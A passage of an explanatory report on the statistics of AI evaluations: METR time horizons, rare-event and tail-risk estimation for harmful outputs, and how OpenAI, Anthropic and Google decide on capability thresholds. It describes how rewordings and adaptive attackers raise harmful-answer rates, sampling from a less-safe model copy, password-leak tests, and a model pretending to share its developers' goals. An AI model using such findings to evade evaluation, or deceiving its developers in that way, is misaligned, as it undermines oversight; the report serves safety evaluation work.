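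| Chance of success on each task | Expected failures | 95% interval for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Within a factor of 4.3 either way |
| 70% | 6 | Within a factor of 4.9 |
| 90% | 2 | Within a factor of 11 |
| 97% | 0.6 | Within a factor of 72 |

The approximation is poor in the last row, where the result depends on whether the model happens to fail any task. If it solves all 20, a longer horizon always fits the results better than a shorter one, so the data give no upper limit. The GPT-5.6 Sol estimate that left out cheating was an extreme case of this problem, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

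A saturated test can still prove that a model has reached some level, but a developer who needs to show that a model is below a dangerous level can't use it. More attempts at the same tasks won't help much, because the model will mostly solve them again, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

METR tried this in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. This is roughly what theory predicts. In the invented example, going from 20 even-odds tasks to 40 would narrow the interval from a factor of 4.3 to a factor of 2.8.

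The new suite also changed what METR was measuring. Time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. As a result, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The time horizons were more precise, but human testers had timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the expanded suite was nearly saturated too.

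### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

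where α is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. The only restriction on its shape is that difficulty can't fall as tasks get longer. In their fuller version, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family tend to be similarly hard. Their estimate of each task's difficulty combines the results of all the models that tried it with what its length would suggest, which is another use of partial pooling.

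The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI models, regardless of how long they took people. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by predicting results on families of tasks they had left out of the fit. Both versions of the curve did better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, and some of those models' new estimates fell outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same. The flexible curve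 therefore improves estimates of past progress more than it reduces uncertainty about the latest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that an AI model's repeated attempts at a task have the same result much more often than METR's statistical model predicts. If attempts were independent and success depended only on the AI model and the task's length, all attempts would have the same result for about 60% of model-task pairs. The real figure was 83%. This is in line with METR's observation that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. Much of what makes a task easy or hard for a particular AI model is therefore separate from the task's length.

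Despite the flat stretch, METR's chart seems to track general ability well. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α on a suitable scale without converting them to minutes, the result almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The ranking and overall trend can be sound even where the horizons in minutes are misleading. Nobody knows whether the relationship between ability and task length stays straight beyond a day of human work. If it has another flat stretch there, horizons could rise sharply even if the models improve little.

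### Stable trend, unstable levels

The human times are also uncertain, but METR's calculation treats each task's time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, which widened the intervals for the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

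Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If one person finishes a task in 3 hours and another gives up after 6, METR uses only the 3 hours, which probably underestimates the task's length. METR left out failures because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This correction moves the horizons in the opposite direction from the ones Barry tried, and there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

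The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is mostly because doubling every human time would also double every time horizon, leaving the number of doublings between two models unchanged. Even an error that affects only the longest tasks makes a modest difference over a long period. The time horizon doubled 7.5 times between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the 12 hours should be 6 or 24, the number of doublings becomes 6.5 or 8.5, which changes the rate by 13%.

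Over a short period, the same error matters much more. A rise that looks like three doublings in a year might be two or four. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. ErnestScribbler also notes that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times would be too short mainly for long tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. The public data can't reveal this bias.

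In a risk judgment, the stability of the trend supports a plan to retest models every few months. It is much less useful to a developer deciding whether a particular model has passed a fixed threshold, such as a time horizon of 40 hours, because that depends on the level of the model's time horizon, not the trend across models.

### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next revision of its task suite on 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

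A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a tenfold increase in a year. The previous suite had given a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure lies between the two, so it confirms rapid growth but doesn't show that growth has recently sped up or slowed down. The interval for Opus 4.6 also included 40 hours, a full working week, so METR could say little about the upper limit of that model's ability.

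In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. If hours on the new suite are comparable with hours on the old one, progress has been near the top of that range.

Models did less well on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

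According to the summary, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can be borderline acceptable and still not worth using. Models had improved at designing evaluations but were still much worse at it than at software. Reinforcement learning may explain some of the difference, since it works best on problems with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its own employees give to models.

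METR says in the update's title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and its earlier publications explain much of the difficulty. Each new generation of models saturates the existing tasks, and longer replacements are expensive to build. A week-long task is also expensive to time, since several people may have to attempt it and some will fail. If METR instead estimates how long a person would take, it adds the kind of error that Barry found hardest to correct.

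Tasks that depend on judgment avoid some of these problems but create others. An expert has to score each attempt, which limits the number of attempts and adds disagreement between scorers. METR also can't place a rating such as "borderline above the bar" on a scale of hours, so it can't combine the rating with the time horizons or easily calculate a rate of improvement. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

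The meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear as tasks get longer. The tasks in METR's earlier suite were self-contained, but people who work on something for months usually collaborate and get feedback. In January, Kwa asked whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job entirely alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. He concluded that the question had no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which a model worked with a person over several exchanges.

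## How can rare successes and failures be estimated?

A time horizon describes tasks that a model completes about half the time. Some of the results that matter most for risk are far rarer, and an evaluator may never see one during testing. A model that gives dangerous instructions in one out of a million conversations will almost certainly pass a test of a thousand conversations, but over a billion conversations, it will give those instructions about a thousand times.

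Average scores hide differences in how often models fail when failures are rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares a model that behaves correctly 99.9% of the time with one that does so 99.999% of the time. Both would probably get a perfect score on a test of 100 questions. Over a million requests, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times.

### The rule of three

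If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is roughly

p = 3/n

because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model has no successes in 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate it would succeed about 300 times in 10,000 attempts. Showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about three million failures in a row.

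An agent that fails a task in a few attempts may still be able to solve it. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. If the agent solves a task one time in ten on average, it has a 43% chance of failing that task in all eight runs. Modified versions of the agent later solved seven of the 83 tasks at least once, but the paper attributes these successes to luck that the original agent could also have had.

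The rule also applies only if every attempt has the same chance of success and one result gives no information about the next. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, states a similar condition for its figures on repeated attempts. Real tests often don't meet this condition. Suppose the 100 attempts were ten attempts at each of ten prompts, and each prompt either always works or never does. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 26%. If a broken tool made every attempt fail, the failures would give no information about the model, however many there were.

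Measuring the rate of a rare event precisely takes even more attempts than putting a limit on it. If the true rate is p, an evaluator needs about 1/(p × r²) attempts to get a standard error of r times p. For a rate of one in 10,000 and a standard error of 10% of that rate, the evaluator needs about a million attempts.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's chance of getting a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. This gives more information than checking whether one answer was harmful, because a query that gets a safe answer once might still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one the next time. Even if a test produces no harmful answers, some of its queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones give an idea of what a larger set of queries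 would contain.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

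Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the highest is 1%. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

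The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

They use the line to forecast three kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

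aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk across many queries can be high even if the risk from each one is small. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict the results for 10,000 or more, extrapolating by up to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For comparison, they made forecasts with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine the curve's tail. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

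| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, but an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

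Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which software can read directly from the model. But a real user could get the same information in many wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key information. Forecasts of whether any query would elicit that information more than 50% of the time were correct in 75% of cases.

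### Sampling from a less safe copy

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that sampling only one can miss most of the risk. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round safety training. The table compares a single answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

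| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and there were so many that even rare mistakes could affect most requests. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one for 63% of requests. Mistakes at that rate can't explain the whole table, because the judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's answers to 82% of the requests, but they could still account for some of the rarest cases.

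To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They changed a copy of the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from the copy, and corrected for the change:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would give answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the copy would.

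Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy does so 20% of the time. In 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Each of these is on average 2,000 times less likely to come from the original than from the copy, so the estimated rate for the original is (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

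The copy has to be unsafe in much the same way as the original. If it mostly writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, a few answers with large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limited this problem by mixing in some of the original model's predictions, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

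They also found that rewording a request can enormously change the risk of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimated chance was 19%.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the larger group had a closely related one in the smaller group. Predicting the worst case among entirely new requests would be harder.

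### Low-probability estimation

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, began a parallel line of work on low-probability estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines this as estimating the chance that a model shows some behaviour on an input drawn at random from a known distribution. When the true chance is very small, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, so it can't distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

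Angell and colleagues fix the request and let the answer vary, whereas Wu and Hilton vary the input and have the model always output its most probable token, so all the chance comes from the input. Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling on the inputs and activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extends it to rare outputs. According to the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts*, importance sampling worked best. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC says it hopes such methods will help prevent the worst behaviour of AI systems, including that of a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

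Later researchers have broken a rare event into a series of more common ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. They kept the prompts that produced the longest answers, changed them slightly, and repeated the selection. If a tenth of the prompts pass each stage, those that pass four stages represent one prompt in 10,000.

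This method needs no access to the model's internals. Eshra and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and changing that distribution changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the results to compare models rather than to predict how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

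### Rare successes at hard tasks

A rare harmful answer could come from any of the queries sent by all users, which can run into billions. The chances for a rare success at a hard task, such as a working attack on a well-defended network, may be limited to the number of attempts one attacker can afford. At the average of about $10 that AISI paid per attempt with its largest token budget, 10,000 attempts would cost $100,000.

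Rare successes are also harder to estimate. The chance that a long attempt succeeds depends on tools, websites and other software, so an evaluator can't calculate it from the model's token probabilities alone. Importance sampling would require a copy of the model that succeeds more often, and an evaluator who had one would want to test it directly as a better-elicited version of the model.

Repeated attempts can still reveal a lot of ability that a single attempt misses. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small model called Tmax-9B solved about 55% of one set of command-line tasks on a single attempt and 84% at least once in 32 attempts. The much stronger GLM-5.2 solved 73% on a single attempt. To judge what a determined user could do with many more attempts, an evaluator needs to know how the share of tasks solved at least once grows beyond 32 attempts.

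Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain its usual shape. On a task with success rate p, the chance of k failures in a row, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. But researchers had found that success averaged over a whole test improves much more slowly, following a power law:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and a and b are positive constants. When pass@k is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved.

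The difference comes from tasks with success rates near zero. For example, a model might solve four tasks in 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts, respectively. The table shows the chance that it has solved each task at least once.

| Attempts | 10% task | 1% task | 0.1% task | 0.01% task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
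| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

The chance of solving any one task goes from low to almost certain within about a hundredfold increase in attempts. The average across tasks rises slowly because different tasks make this change at different numbers of attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, b is 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. When more tasks are bunched near zero, b is smaller and the unsolved share falls more slowly.

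They checked this on Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and on data from repeated attempts to get leading models to answer 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because attacks succeeded on it faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt worked within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate.

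An evaluator can therefore predict success at large k by estimating the distribution of success rates instead of extending the average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues' method accounts for the number of tasks with no successes, without assuming that their true success rates are zero. On simulated data, its error in estimating b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the curve.

Pass@k at large k depends largely on the tasks with no observed successes, which the evaluator knows least about. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks and never solves 30 of them. Within 10,000 attempts at each task, it would solve nearly all of those 30 if its true success rate on each were 0.1%, but none if they were impossible for it. Pass@10,000 could therefore be anywhere from 70% to almost 100%. Fitting a distribution gives a single estimate only if the evaluator assumes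 that the unsolved tasks continue the pattern of the solved ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this pattern may exist partly because test designers choose tasks with a range of difficulties. An attacker's targets might have a different range.

### When the unseen tail is different

All the forecasts above assume that the unobserved part of the tail resembles the observed part. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined this assumption for the method of Jones and colleagues.

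They divide the error of the forecast, apart from a remainder that is small for many distributions, into three parts:

forecast − actual = T + C − G

T is noise from the choice of test prompts, and it usually makes the forecast slightly too high. C comes from extending a straight line through a tail that curves, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. G is the effect of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that appears in real use but not in the test, and it always makes the forecast too low.

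Underestimates were common on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. Forecasts by Jones and colleagues had been too low only about a third of the time, perhaps because a single model had written all the queries on each topic, which would make them more alike than prompts from thousands of people.

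A better forecasting formula can't fully solve this, because common prompts may contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model so that the forecast would be more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger one that stood in for real use, made a forecast from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error.

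In the main experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Each test set had 44 prompts and usually contained none of the strongest attacks, while the larger set had 891 and usually contained at least one. The new training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen. Ordinary training, which only taught the model to leak less, reduced the error less than sixfold, although both kinds of training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a simple game where an agent had to avoid traps, the new training reduced the error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training.

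A model can be predictable and still unsafe. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum allowed only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk. When they removed this restriction and kept the same split of prompts throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and mostly on artificial tasks.

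### New users, adaptive attackers and changed models

Tail estimates can fail when new people start using a model, or when existing users find new uses for it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a model's failure rate depends on who is using it and for what. When Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts in the password experiment from only the mildest kind of attack and checked them against the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

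Developers can reduce this problem by testing on prompts from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, has a new model generate the next reply, and measures how often that reply is undesirable. OpenAI reports that when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. But past conversations can't include uses that nobody has tried, and Eshra and colleagues point out that the method is less precise for very rare events. Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations.

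Adaptive attackers break the assumption in a different way, because they don't choose queries at random. If one query in a million works, someone sending random queries would need about a million attempts, but an attacker who learns from each refusal might need a hundred. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Angell and colleagues found that rewording has a large effect, which suggests that such a search could often succeed. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt.

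A tail estimate also applies only to the version of the model that the evaluator tested. A gentler variant of Schwarzer and Niekum's training changed a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts very little, but it reduced the highest chance of a password leak about 400-fold on average. Another small update could make the model less safe without altering its average scores, so evaluators need to repeat tail estimates even after updates that seem minor.

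Developers can check some of these forecasts after release by comparing the predicted rates with what users encounter. This works for behaviours that happen often enough to measure and cause little enough harm to be tolerated in the meantime. If a single occurrence would be catastrophic, developers have to rely on the forecast without this check.

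## How do developers and evaluators judge risk from uncertain results?

To decide whether a company may release a model, people have to compare the estimate of what it can do, or how often, with some level of danger, allow for what the tests missed and choose safeguards. Most large developers have published a framework for doing this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve developers' policies, finds that most of these developers describe dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with them.

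### From score to decision: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI went through the whole process with its Astra model in the summer of 2026. It began with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. In this case the harm was a cyberattack on well-protected systems.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open up new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general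 goal.

No test directly measures whether a model has Critical cyber capability. The definition uses the word "many" without giving a number, and a simulated network differs from a real power company's network, so experts have to interpret the results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinions. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

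OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for a firmer answer. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covered. OpenAI was responding partly to Astra's test results and partly to the break-in at Hugging Face by other models.

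By 1 September OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The safeguards had therefore been in place for more than three weeks before OpenAI was confident that its rules required them.

### Ruling a capability in or out

Sometimes a developer can't tell from the evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 50% success rate on some kind of attack, and the model makes 100 independent attempts. If 70 succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 60% to 79%, so the model is very probably over the threshold. If 45 succeed, the interval is about 35% to 55%, so the true rate could plausibly be on either side.

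With 30 successes, the interval is about 21% to 40%. This is weaker evidence against the capability than 70 successes would be for it, because the interval doesn't account for under-elicitation. To rule the capability out, the company also has to argue that nobody it is worried about could get much more out of the model than its own testers did. Under OpenAI's framework, tests should therefore use the best available scaffold and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

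When evaluation results are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, so the burden fell on anyone who wanted to show that these were unnecessary.

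Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned whether a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement stated that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers that block dangerous requests about these weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

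Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Opus 4 is better evidence of how the company treated uncertainty at the time than of whether the model could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic did not claim that it could, though people sometimes cite the decision as proof. If safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, it makes sense to add them even when the model has probably not crossed the threshold. This is harder to justify when the safeguard is a halt to training, because halting unnecessarily would be a much greater burden.

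### When the tests stop ruling anything out

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The tests therefore no longer helped to rule out the next level of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

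Passing all the tests didn't prove that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, because the tests consisted of short, well-defined problems, and research also involves choosing which problems to work on. The tests couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold, so Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions instead.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, a survey of how staff used the model gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could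 do all of the work itself.

Even accurate answers would be difficult to interpret, because a researcher who works twice as fast does not make a company's models improve twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which algorithms improve with both researchers' labour and the computing power available for experiments:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

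If compute stays the same, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 41%. Capabilities also depend on training compute, so Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall capabilities to improve twice as fast. That would require four to nine times as much labour, and she estimates that sustaining the pace would take about ten times as much, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of around twelvefold. This is consistent with her estimate, but her model is deliberately simple and the staff are reporting on themselves, so the agreement is not strong support for either figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speedup from an earlier model as very unlikely.

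### What Anthropic and Google now require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, works differently from the version that covered Opus 4. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the policy calls for an overall argument about risk instead of a list of tests to pass. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. Its reason is that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

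The wording of each threshold affects how much evidence it takes to cross it. For sabotage by a misaligned model, it is enough that a widely used AI system could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. The threshold for automated research requires more. Anthropic considers a model to have crossed it if the company determines that one of two conditions holds:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
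2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more compute normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective.

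Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the model won't enable a catastrophe. But Anthropic itself determines whether its own models have crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

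Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 2025 policy instead required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in elicitation. The new schedule covers more kinds of progress, but it gives Anthropic more discretion over what counts as significant.

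Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning evaluations, followed by a broader analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the addition but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

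### Safety margins

A developer that acts only when a test shows a model at the threshold will often act too late. The test may have missed some of the model's ability, and the next model may be well past the threshold before anyone tests it. A developer that uses a safety margin treats the threshold as crossed once a test result comes within a set distance of it.

Developers who follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps them comply with the AI Act, should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for weaknesses in the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation or a poor record with similar assessments, and for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. Developers choose the size of the margin, which must be appropriate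 to the risk.

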